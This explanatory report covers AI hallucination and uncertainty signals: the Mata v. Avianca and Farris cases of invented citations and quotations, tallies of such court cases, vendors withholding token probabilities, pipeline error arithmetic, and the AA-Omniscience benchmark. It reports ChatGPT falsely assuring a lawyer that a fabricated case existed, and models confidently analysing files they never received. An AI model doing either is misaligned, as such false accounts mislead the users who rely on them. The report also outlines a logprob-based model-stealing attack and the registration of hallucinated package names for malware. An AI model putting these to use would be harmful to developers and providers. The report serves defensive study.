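The 37-point difference shows what better signals could achieve rather than what a developer can expect now, because no real system can place hedges by looking up the correct answer. Training a model to state its confidence more faithfully would help only to the extent that its confidence can identify errors. Poelitz and colleagues found that how well it did so varied even within one game. GPT-4.1's probabilities had an AUROC of 0.65 across all 554 recorded moves with a known answer, but only 0.50 on the 228 harder moves they drew on for the study.

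## Invented citations in court filings

Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer with about 30 years' experience, used ChatGPT to research a court filing in early 2023, assuming it was "like a super search engine". It gave him court decisions that did not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel reconstructed what happened from Schwartz's chat history and testimony, then sanctioned him in June 2023.

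### Mata v. Avianca

Schwartz's client, Roberto Mata, said that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on an Avianca flight. The airline asked the court to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Schwartz wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused, or "tolled", the limit. His firm's research service had limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT for the first time and told it to argue the point.

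ChatGPT first replied that the answer depended on the law of the country where the passenger sued, and then that bankruptcy did pause the limit. It cited no cases. Schwartz then typed requests including "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT produced summaries and excerpts of decisions. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly decided by a federal appeals court in 2019.

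Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca read it for style but did not look up any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven. Castel searched as well, could not find several, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. The lawyers submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. Castel called the legal analysis in the *Varghese* excerpt "gibberish". The excerpt also starts as a claim over the death of George Varghese and turns into a claim by Anish Varghese, who was denied boarding on an overbooked flight.

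Schwartz also asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case". It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial legal databases. He gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. In his first affidavit, he suggested that the answer had reassured him before he submitted the cases. In his second, he said he asked only after Castel had threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the truth.

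Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. He also made them write to Mata and to each judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of a decision. He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, largely because they stood by the cases after others had questioned them.

### Where a warning could have prompted a check

When ChatGPT listed the cases, it had its first chance to give Schwartz the warning he needed, which was that they might not exist. It had hedged once before, about which country's law applied, but courts have generally read the treaty as setting a uniform time limit.

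Another came when he searched for *Varghese* and could not find it. His testimony does not make clear whether he did this before the original filing or before he submitted the excerpts. He explained the failure away: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed." If ChatGPT had marked the citation as doubtful, he would have had reason to consider that it was invented. ChatGPT could also have included a similar warning with the longer excerpts for the court and in its reply to his direct question.

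It is unclear how much these warnings would have changed what the lawyers did. Avianca's brief was a stronger warning than any hedge, and they did not withdraw the filing after receiving it. But by then, checking the cases properly meant admitting a serious mistake to a judge. If Schwartz had checked them before filing, he would have lost some time and a weak argument.

Asking ChatGPT again could not verify the case, because the model generated its answer the same way it had generated the case. It cannot have found *Varghese* on Westlaw, which did not contain it. Earlier messages had also presented the case as real, which probably made "yes" a likely continuation, as with the explanations in the Irvine experiments. Asking for the facts of *Varghese* in several new conversations and comparing the replies would have been a better test, as with the three wrong birthdays. Without ChatGPT's token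 probabilities, nobody can tell whether the model had any uncertainty that it failed to report.

### Why a citation is convincing

ChatGPT gave the *Varghese* citation as 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). This means page 1339 of volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series, and a 2019 decision by the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. A person who writes a citation this detailed has normally looked the case up, since hardly anyone could supply the numbers otherwise. A language model can supply them without looking anything up. The format recurs constantly in legal text, so a model can learn it as it learns spelling, but the numbers for a particular case are arbitrary and can't be inferred from the format.

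The citation format also has no way to mark a page number, such as 1339, as uncertain. The surrounding details made the case more believable. Schwartz mentioned the case names and the judges "from the correct locations", and two of the three judges named in *Varghese* sat on the Eleventh Circuit, while the third, Patrick Higginbotham, sat on the Fifth. The volume was also real, but the citation led to an unrelated case, *J.D. v. Azar*.

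Citations are unusually easy to check. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free tool from the non-profit Free Law Project that finds a case from its citation. A version for developers checks every citation in a document against a database of more than 18 million. These tools would have exposed *Varghese*, but they cannot determine whether a real case supports the argument, so, as Hicks says, someone has to read it.

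### Invented quotations from a legal research product

In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), all the cited authorities existed. Steven Howe, a lawyer for 40 years, represented a man who had pleaded guilty to drug charges and was appealing a sentencing increase for leading others. A member of Howe's staff uploaded court documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI program, to create a first draft, and Howe then spent six hours adding to it.

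The judges became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources, two earlier decisions and the official commentary on sentencing. The brief also misdescribed both decisions. It said the court had reversed a similar increase in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. It quoted *United States v. Anthony* as saying there was no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, although he had conceded that he had.

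The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, replaced him, and sent its opinion to the chief judge to consider disciplinary proceedings. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs.

A citation lookup would have found both decisions and might have reassured Howe. A useful warning would have had to be about the quotations. Software could provide one by searching each decision for the quoted words, without estimating the model's confidence. That search would not have caught the false account of *Washington*, which someone could only have caught by reading the decision.

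False citations can also get past several readers and into a court order. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) describes a divorced couple's dispute over a dog. One side's lawyer cited nonexistent cases, and the other side's lawyer failed to notice and repeated them in a draft order for the court. A court commissioner, who has since become a judge, signed it. The appeals court held that the second side had lost its right to object. According to the Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations*, the appeals court also warned judges to verify authorities before signing orders and imposed a $5,000 fine on the lawyer who had repeatedly cited the cases.

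### How many cases courts have found

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, has kept a public database called *AI Hallucination Cases* since April 2025. It covers court decisions from around the world that deal with hallucinated content. To qualify, a decision must normally find or imply that someone relied on such content, although Charlotin includes some in which the court did not confirm the use of AI. An entry may record only a warning. The database cannot show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented material, because it omits false citations that no court noticed and does not count the filings in which AI caused no problem.

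Charlotin's page listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By late November the total was 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in the database on 12 October. Of these, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Most of the lawyers' entries did not list the AI tool used. Of the 117 that did, about 57 listed ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 listed a product sold to lawyers.

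Yearly figures show a rise, while quarterly figures for 2026 show a decline. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, gives American figures of 11 in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 by late July 2026, and describes a rapid acceleration. Robert's quarterly figures for 2026 fall from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered".

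The fall may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin keeps adding older decisions. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and late November, more than the 117 it listed for the whole fourth quarter. Further additions could close much of the gap between the second and third quarters.

Even an unchanged count would suggest some improvement if more people are using AI. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in over a third of this year's civil suits, excluding debt collection, in two California counties. However, the database records only what courts notice, and a false quotation from a real case is harder to notice than a case that does not exist.

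### Who has to check, and who is at fault

American courts make whoever signs a filing responsible for checking it. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the signer certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the filing. Judge Castel held that a fake opinion is not "existing law". The Sixth Circuit added in *Farris* that lawyers must verify their citations whatever tool they use, including products from trusted legal publishers.

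Under American Bar Association guidance quoted by Vaquill, law firm managers must set clear policies on AI, and the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task. Florida's court rules now go further and require filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. Vaquill reports that the Fifth Circuit considered but declined to adopt a certification rule for AI use. In February 2026, that court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said the penalty would probably have been lower if she had been more forthcoming.

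One could conclude that the professional who failed to check is wholly at fault, and *Mata* supports this view better than most cases. Schwartz knew of free websites where he could look up citations, searched for one citation, failed to find it, and used it anyway. A court also has good reason to hold the signer fully responsible, since the signer promised that the filing was sound.

However, this doesn't fully explain why false citations reach courts, because most of the people in the American entries are not professionals. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, in a passage quoted on programmer Simon Willison's website, argues that people who cannot afford a lawyer naturally turn to cheap AI tools, and calls it "a scandal that so many have been betrayed by them".

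Professionals can also misunderstand what a tool has checked. Markus Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who wrongly believed that her AI platform was connected to Westlaw and checked its own citations. Nonexistent authorities appeared across eight filings. A label such as "not checked against a legal database" would have corrected her mistake without any measure of the model's confidence. A 2025 study by Varun Magesh and others, cited by the UNC Law Library, found that specialised AI legal research tools also hallucinated, at rates of 17% to 33%.

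If Charlotin is right that better models explain the recent fall, the tools are part of the cause of invented citations, because lawyers already had a duty to check in 2023. Greater caution after three years of publicity and fines could also have contributed to the fall, and the database cannot separate the two effects.

Unlike Schwartz's filing, Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, published in May 2026, was checked by a second person. Rosenbaum used ChatGPT and Claude in his research, and he says he marked in his notes which information came from AI and sent those claims to a fact-checker affiliated with the publisher. Within a week of publication, *The New York Times* asked him about several suspicious quotations, and he confirmed that AI had produced the errors. The journalist Kara Swisher and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett objected to words the book attributed to them.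 Another quotation came from a radio interview, but Rosenbaum's book cited a book by the speaker instead.

Rosenbaum's notes were a form of uncertainty signal, but they apparently marked only which material came from AI, not which claims were doubtful. Either he had not marked the false quotations or the check missed them. Quotation marks, like case citations, normally mean that someone has consulted the source. Kyle Orland, who interviewed Rosenbaum for *Ars Technica*, observed that fact-checkers are used to assuming that an author has copied a direct quotation word for word. Rosenbaum told him that future checks would probably have to trace every quotation to its source, which the Sixth Circuit already expects of lawyers.

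## The removal of token probabilities from commercial model interfaces

A lawyer or fact-checker can trace a quotation to its source before relying on it, but programs often act on a model's output before anyone reads it, for example by sorting an email, filling in a database field or running code. These programs reach the model through an application programming interface (API), a service that accepts text and returns the model's reply. If the reply carries no uncertainty signal, the program will treat a guess and a well-founded answer the same way. Token probabilities are the easiest signal to provide because the model already computes them, but several leading commercial models no longer return them.

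### What a program can do with token probabilities

When Google added the feature to its Gemini models, Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, showed developers how to use it. In one example, a model must label the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as positive, negative or neutral. The API returns the label with its logprob, along with the logprobs of the alternatives. Raising *e* to the power of a logprob turns it back into a probability:

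| Label | Logprob | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −0.0214 | 97.9% |
| Positive | −4.8219 | 0.8% |
| Negative | −5.6293 | 0.4% |

Dong describes two rules that a program could apply to these numbers. One accepts a label only if its probability exceeds a cut-off, such as 90%. The other compares the two highest logprobs and sends the case to a person if they are too close. The rules can give different results. If the probabilities were 60%, 30% and 10%, the top label would be twice as likely as the next, so their logprobs would differ by 0.69. The label would pass a minimum margin of 0.5 but fail the 90% cut-off.

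A program can also respond to low confidence without involving a person. It can retry with a stronger model, search for documents, or stop before doing something hard to undo. The trivia system, for example, looked up documents only when Qwen3-4B's confidence was low.

Probabilities are easiest to use when the answer is one token from a short list. For longer answers, Dong suggests averaging the tokens' log probabilities to estimate how well the retrieved documents support the text. In his demonstration, the average was highest when the system had retrieved the right passage from a fictional knowledge base. The average measures how well the text fits the passage, which may itself be wrong, and it also reflects phrasing. Because post-training can distort a model's probabilities, a developer has to check how well calibrated they are before relying on a cut-off.

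### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic provide

According to *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of OpenAI's two main API interfaces, the "logprobs" setting returns the log probability of each output token, but support for settings varies between models, especially the newer reasoning models. These models write hidden reasoning before they reply, and a reasoning effort setting controls how much. On some models, developers can turn the reasoning off by setting this to "none".

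GPT-5, released in August 2025, and its smaller versions GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano return an error if a program requests logprobs. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, the next two models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, do return logprobs, but only when reasoning effort is "none", the default for GPT-5.2.

The same condition applies to the GPT-6 family, but two of its models, GPT-6 Astra (the most capable of the family) and GPT-6.1 Sol, have no "none" setting, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. For GPT-6.2, which comes in Astra and Sol versions, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to leave out the logprobs settings altogether and to replace "none" with "low".

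OpenAI will also shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, older models that many developers used for this purpose, on 14 January 2027. It recommends replacing them with GPT-6 Luna, its fastest and cheapest GPT-6 model. Developers can keep their logprobs on Luna if they set reasoning to "none", but they will lose them if they move to the most capable model instead.

Documented support may not always work either. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers reported server errors when they asked GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for the probabilities of alternative tokens, which Dong's second rule requires. One of them later found that these requests had started to work with GPT-5.4.

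Google launched logprobs on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025 but has since withdrawn them from newer models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a fault or a decision, and was told that the system was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". The reply gave no reason. In September 2026, Google Cloud's official reference, *Generate content with the Gemini API*, still listed the logprobs settings without restricting them to older models. A developer who relied on it would discover the change only when a request failed.

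The dates of Google's changes are approximate because they come from users. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, several developers reported that Google's simpler developer API had begun rejecting requests for logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash around 24 October 2025, although Vertex AI still accepted them. None of the developers had found an announcement. Vertex AI later began rejecting these requests for Gemini 3 and 3.1, according to *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*. One user there said that Gemini 2.5 had also stopped returning logprobs, but another user, J_Kvt, still received them from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

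Anthropic has withdrawn nothing, because it has never offered logprobs, according to an article that O'Reilly republished from the newsletter *Asimov's Addendum*.

| Model | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Yes, until January 2027 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano | No |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | Only without reasoning |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra | Only without reasoning |
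| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | No |
| Gemini 2.5 | Added in 2025; users disagree about current support |
| Gemini 3 and later 3.X models | No, according to the forum reply |
| Claude models | Never offered |
| Open-weight models run on one's own computers | Yes |

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. Whoever runs the model can read the probability of every possible token at every step, including during the reasoning, as well as the activations that probes need. A company that hosts an open model for others may expose less, but the serving software doesn't necessarily impose this limit. Hugging Face's Text Generation Inference, for example, can return logprobs for the chosen tokens and their main alternatives, as a reply in *Add scores output from TGI* explains.

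### Why a company might withhold them

OpenAI's guides give no more reason than Google's forum reply did. The O'Reilly article suggests that companies want to make distillation harder. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another, and token probabilities make each example more informative. For the restaurant sentence, the reply shows only the label "Neutral", while the logprobs also show that the original model gave "Positive" about twice the probability of "Negative". Estimating that ratio from replies alone would take many hundreds of requests, because "Positive" would come up only about once in 124 replies.

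Probabilities can also reveal part of a model directly. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues exploited the model's last step, where it multiplies a list of *h* numbers by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. If *h* is 1,024 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, every list of 50,000 scores is a combination of the same 1,024 basic lists. Someone who collects enough score lists can therefore work out *h* and, up to an unknown change of coordinates, the matrix.

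The API returned only the few highest logprobs, so the researchers used another setting, which adds a chosen amount to a token's score, to raise one token after another into that group. They recovered the final matrix of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block or limit the attack.

That attack recovered only one layer of the model, and OpenAI continued to offer logprobs on later models, including GPT-4o. Distillation is a more lasting concern, but hiding the probabilities only slows it down, because developers can train on another model's text alone. Li and colleagues did this when they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on solutions from a DeepSeek model.

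The O'Reilly article accepts that companies must consider the risk of distillation, but it calls the restrictions a policy choice because showing logprobs would cost almost nothing. It calls for companies to return at least the 20 most likely tokens at every step. Companies could instead return a single calibrated score for each answer, an option the article does not discuss. A program could use the score to decide when to stop, while an imitator would get much less information than from 20 probabilities per token. The score's usefulness would depend on how well it separated correct answers from incorrect ones, and outsiders would have to test it because they could not see how the company had computed it.

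### Why the last tokens say little after long reasoning

There is also a technical argument for dropping logprobs from reasoning models. The probability of an answer token depends on all the text before it, including the hidden reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer is B", the model will give B a probability close to 1, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

Suppose that a model's reasoning leads to B in 60% of attempts and to C in the other 40%, and that it then gives its chosen letter a probability of 0.99 and the other letter 0.01. The probability that it will answer B, before any reasoning, is

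0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598

A program that sends the question once will see a probability of 0.99 next to whichever letter the model returns. The uncertainty is in which of two lines of reasoning the model follows, and the probabilities of the final tokens do not include it. But when GPT-5.2 answers with reasoning effort set to "none", the probability of its first answer token has to reflect that uncertainty, so the program would see a value near 0.6.

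OpenAI allows logprobs only when reasoning is off, which is consistent with this argument, but it has not given the argument as its reason. Nor does the argument justify withholding the probabilities of the reasoning. Li and colleagues found that confidence measured within finished solutions from a model trained with GRPO helped to select the correct ones. The O'Reilly article calls for logprobs over both the reasoning and the answer, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now supply only summaries of the reasoning. A developer can still estimate the 60–40 split without probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly, but this multiplies the cost.

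### What a pipeline loses

Many applications call a model several times in a row. A program might extract terms from a contract, look up the parties, compare dates and draft a letter, with each step using the result of the one before. If there are ten such steps, each is right 97% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

About one run in four contains an error, even though each step looks reliable. Now add a signal that flags 80% of the errors, and suppose that someone corrects every flagged step. The chance of an uncorrected error at each step falls from 3% to 0.6%, and the chance that all ten steps are right becomes

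0.994¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

To make up for losing a signal this good, a developer would need a model that was right at 99.4% of steps, which means one that made a fifth as many errors. Newer models do make fewer errors, and for some tasks the improvement may be worth more than the lost logprobs.

#### False alarms

The calculation leaves out the correct steps that the signal flags by mistake. Suppose it flags 10% of them. In 1,000 runs there are 10,000 steps, of which 300 are wrong and 9,700 are right. The signal flags 240 of the wrong steps and 970 of the right ones, so four in five flags are false alarms. If a person takes five minutes to check each flag, the 1,210 checks take about 100 hours and rescue about 204 runs, or half an hour per rescued run. That is little time to spend on a legal filing but a lot to spend on sorting customer emails.

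It is still much better than checking at random. With the same 1,210 checks spread randomly over the 10,000 steps, the reviewer would find only about 12% of the errors, and the success rate would rise from 74% to about 77%. Checking every step would take more than 800 hours.

False alarms do more damage if the program stops at every flag. Only 28% of runs then get through all ten steps without a flag and finish (0.879¹⁰). Of those, 93% are right, but nearly three quarters of all runs stop early, most of them because of a false alarm. The signal is useful only if the program can do something useful when a step is flagged.

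A flag that catches 80% of errors and wrongly marks 10% of correct answers has an AUROC of 0.85. Model confidence in the Irvine experiments and GPT-4.1's probabilities in the puzzle game both had lower AUROCs, so the 94% figure depends on a better signal than token probabilities often provide.

#### Errors that come together

Errors in a real pipeline are seldom independent, because some tasks are harder than others. Keep the average at 97%, but let nine tasks in ten be so easy that the model never fails, while each step of the tenth task is right only 70% of the time. The success rate without any signal is then

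0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

The success rate here is about 90%, much higher than 74%, because the errors are concentrated in the same few runs. The signal also helps less. If it still catches 80% of the errors, the success rate rises to 95%, a gain of 5 points rather than 20. If the model is confidently wrong on the hard tasks, so that the signal catches only 40% of the errors there, the success rate rises to 91%, a gain of 1 point.

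A developer therefore cannot work out the signal's benefit from the average reliability of a step. They would need to measure how often whole runs fail and how many errors the signal catches in the failed runs. Replacing logprobs with a second model as a checker leaves the same difficulty, since two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

### Failures that software passes on

In these calculations, an error at one step makes the result wrong but doesn't stop the run. A conventional program usually stops or reports an error when an input is missing, but a language model can fluently answer a question about a file it never received.

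OpenAI removed the images from questions in CharXiv, a benchmark about charts in scientific papers, and counted how often its models answered anyway. It published the results when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Its earlier reasoning model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Both figures also appear in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay credited to Claude (in Hetzscholdt, 2026). If 1% of the images sent to a service failed to load, 1,000 out of 100,000 requests would arrive without an image. At these rates, o3 would invent an answer to about 867 of them and GPT-5 to about 90.

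The essay separates this from ordinary hallucination because a model that analyzes a missing file also implies that it has read the file. It lists several causes that a user may never see, including scanned pages with no readable text, files cut off at a length limit, and links behind a login. Training has clearly reduced the problem, but conventional software is the better remedy here. Before calling the model, a program can check whether a file arrived and how much text it contains, and report both to the user. The check needs no confidence estimate and works with any model.

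Language models also sometimes generate code that calls for software packages that do not exist. Packages are collections of ready-made code that programmers download by name from public registries. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues used 16 models to generate 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented more than 205,000 different package names. They date from 2024 or earlier, so current rates may be lower.

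When a model invents a package name, the installation normally fails, which exposes the error. But anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker can register one that models often invent and put harmful code in the package. The installation then succeeds without an error message. The attack is practical because models often repeat the same invented names. Spracklen and colleagues took a sample of prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times, and 43% of the names came back every time. Comparing repeated answers would therefore have missed many of them, and checking the registry doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name. A company can instead restrict installation to a list of approved packages.

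#### From one model to the next

Developers increasingly divide a task among several agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps. One agent may search for information, another analyse it and a third write the report. The agents usually exchange text, so if the first gave a contract date a probability of 0.4, the second receives only the sentence containing the date and treats it as evidence when computing its own probabilities.

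A low probability at the first step can thus become a high one at the second. The models that Zhou, Medina and Chawla tested similarly showed little uncertainty when a supplied passage misled them. A developer who records logprobs only at the last step of a chain of agents may see no reason to check the answer. To keep the signal, the developer has to record it at the step where the doubt arose and design the system to carry it forward.

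OpenAI's prompting advice includes instructions that can help or hinder a model's ability to express uncertainty. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI suggested telling the model never to fabricate exact figures or references when uncertain and, in legal or financial work, to check its answer for numbers that the supplied documents do not support. For GPT-6.2, it recommends asking the model to state its assumptions. But one of its suggested prompts for GPT-6 includes the instruction "Do not introduce unsolicited warnings, disclaimers, approval flows". The instruction has a reasonable aim, which is to stop the model from pausing for permission over hypothetical risks, but an agent that follows it broadly might also omit a warning that the next agent needed. OpenAI's guide reports no test of whether this happens.

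OpenAI's API can force a reply to follow a fixed format, so a developer could require a source field and a probability field for every claim that an agent passes on. The format ensures that the fields are filled in, but not that their contents are accurate. Without access to token probabilities, the developer has to rely on the model's stated confidence, which was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones in the four models that Kumaran and colleagues studied.

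### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, requires some companies to disclose the accuracy of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The provider must declare that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the instructions to cover the accuracy a deployer can expect, any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it and, where applicable, information that helps the deployer interpret the system's output.

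The declared accuracy describes the system as a whole, so it does not show a deployer which outputs are wrong. Neither article requires a provider to attach a probability to each output or to pass on token probabilities. A provider could argue that these probabilities help deployers interpret the output, but the Act leaves the choice of method open.

The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

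## AA-Omniscience, a test that gives models the choice not to answer

A model with 60% accuracy may get the other 40% of questions wrong or decline to answer them. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 short factual questions, distinguishes between these two cases (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, launched it in November 2025.

The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources, then revised or removed those that were ambiguous or depended on a particular document. The developers also tested models from several companies on the questions to make sure the questions were hard. A model's score therefore does not show how often it is wrong on the easier questions most people ask.

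The model has no documents or search tools. Its instructions are to give only the answer, and to be clear if it does not know or needs more information, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The prompt does not mention confidence or state a penalty, though Jackson and colleagues describe it as an instruction to answer only if confident. Each model therefore has to set its own threshold for answering, and a different prompt might change the results, as one added line about abstaining did in Moon's experiments.

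Another model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question requires the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the tested model says it does not know and then suggests two possible answers, the grader counts the reply as not attempted. A reply graded incorrect is therefore close to a confident hallucination, since the model gave a wrong answer without saying it did not know.

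If *n* is the number of questions, *c* the number of correct answers and *i* the number of incorrect ones, the three main measures are

accuracy = *c*/*n*

hallucination rate = *i*/(*n* − *c*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*)/*n*

Partially correct answers and abstentions add nothing to the net score, which the paper calls the Omniscience Index. The index runs from −100 to 100 and uses the penalty rule from the *Nature* study with a penalty of 1, so a guess raises the expected score if it has more than a 50% chance of being right.

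### From the launch to version 1.1

At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero: Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4. The others gave more wrong answers than right. The table combines figures from the paper and from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The other entries are calculated from the formulas.

| Model, November 2025 | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
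|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | just above 0 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per hundred questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, answered far fewer questions correctly than GPT-5 but had a higher net score, because it abstained on most of the questions it did not get right.

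Scores rose quickly over the following year, but developers raised them in different ways. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place soon after the launch with a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. To beat Claude 4.1 Opus with that hallucination rate, it must have answered about half the questions correctly. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the rate was 38 points lower for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 raised its net score by 7 points over the previous version, but its hallucination rate also rose, by 14 points to 50%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* attributes this to the model answering more often when uncertain.

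In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at maximum effort, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was 4 points higher. If its net score at that setting was close to its scores of 43 and 44 at two lower settings, it was wrong on about 19% of the questions, while GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong on about 38%. Most of the improvement would then have come from abstaining on questions that the older model got wrong.

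In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1. At the start of November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) listed these leaders:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (lower effort), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
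| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Google released another model, Gemini 4 Neon, later that month.

The score of 54 is not directly comparable with the winning score of 5 from a year earlier because the test had changed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, which developers could have used in training. It also added new questions and corrected faulty ones. The grader changed from a Gemini 2.5 model at launch to GPT-5.6 Luna, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in August.

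Dropping easy questions lowers some measures more than others. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and 200 wrong, and abstains on 200. Its net score is 40 and its hallucination rate is 50%. If the evaluator removes 200 questions that the model got right, the net score falls to 25, but the hallucination rate stays at 50% because it is calculated only from wrong answers and abstentions. Most models scored lower on version 1.1, but Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46, up from the 43 that Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* shows for the old version. Since the model was the same, the rise reflects the change of questions and perhaps chance.

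The improvement over the year is still real, because GPT-6 Astra scored 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 on the old version of the test. However, the company had changed the grader and corrected some of its other methods by then.

### Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon

The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so it was wrong on 22% of the questions and abstained or was partly right on the other 10%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, was 22/32, or about 69%.

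For Gemini 4 Carbon, the net score and hallucination rate are enough to work out the accuracy. If *a* is the share of right answers, the share of wrong ones is 0.11(1 − *a*), and

*a* − 0.11(1 − *a*) = 0.54

which gives *a* ≈ 0.59. Carbon was wrong on about 5% of the questions and gave no full answer to the remaining 37%.

A reader who gets an answer from Carbon can therefore expect it to be wrong about 7% of the time, compared with 24% for Fable. (Both figures leave out partly right answers.) Fable gave about 9 more right answers per hundred questions and 17 more wrong ones. Whether that is a good exchange depends on the cost of an error, and the ranking changes with the penalty:

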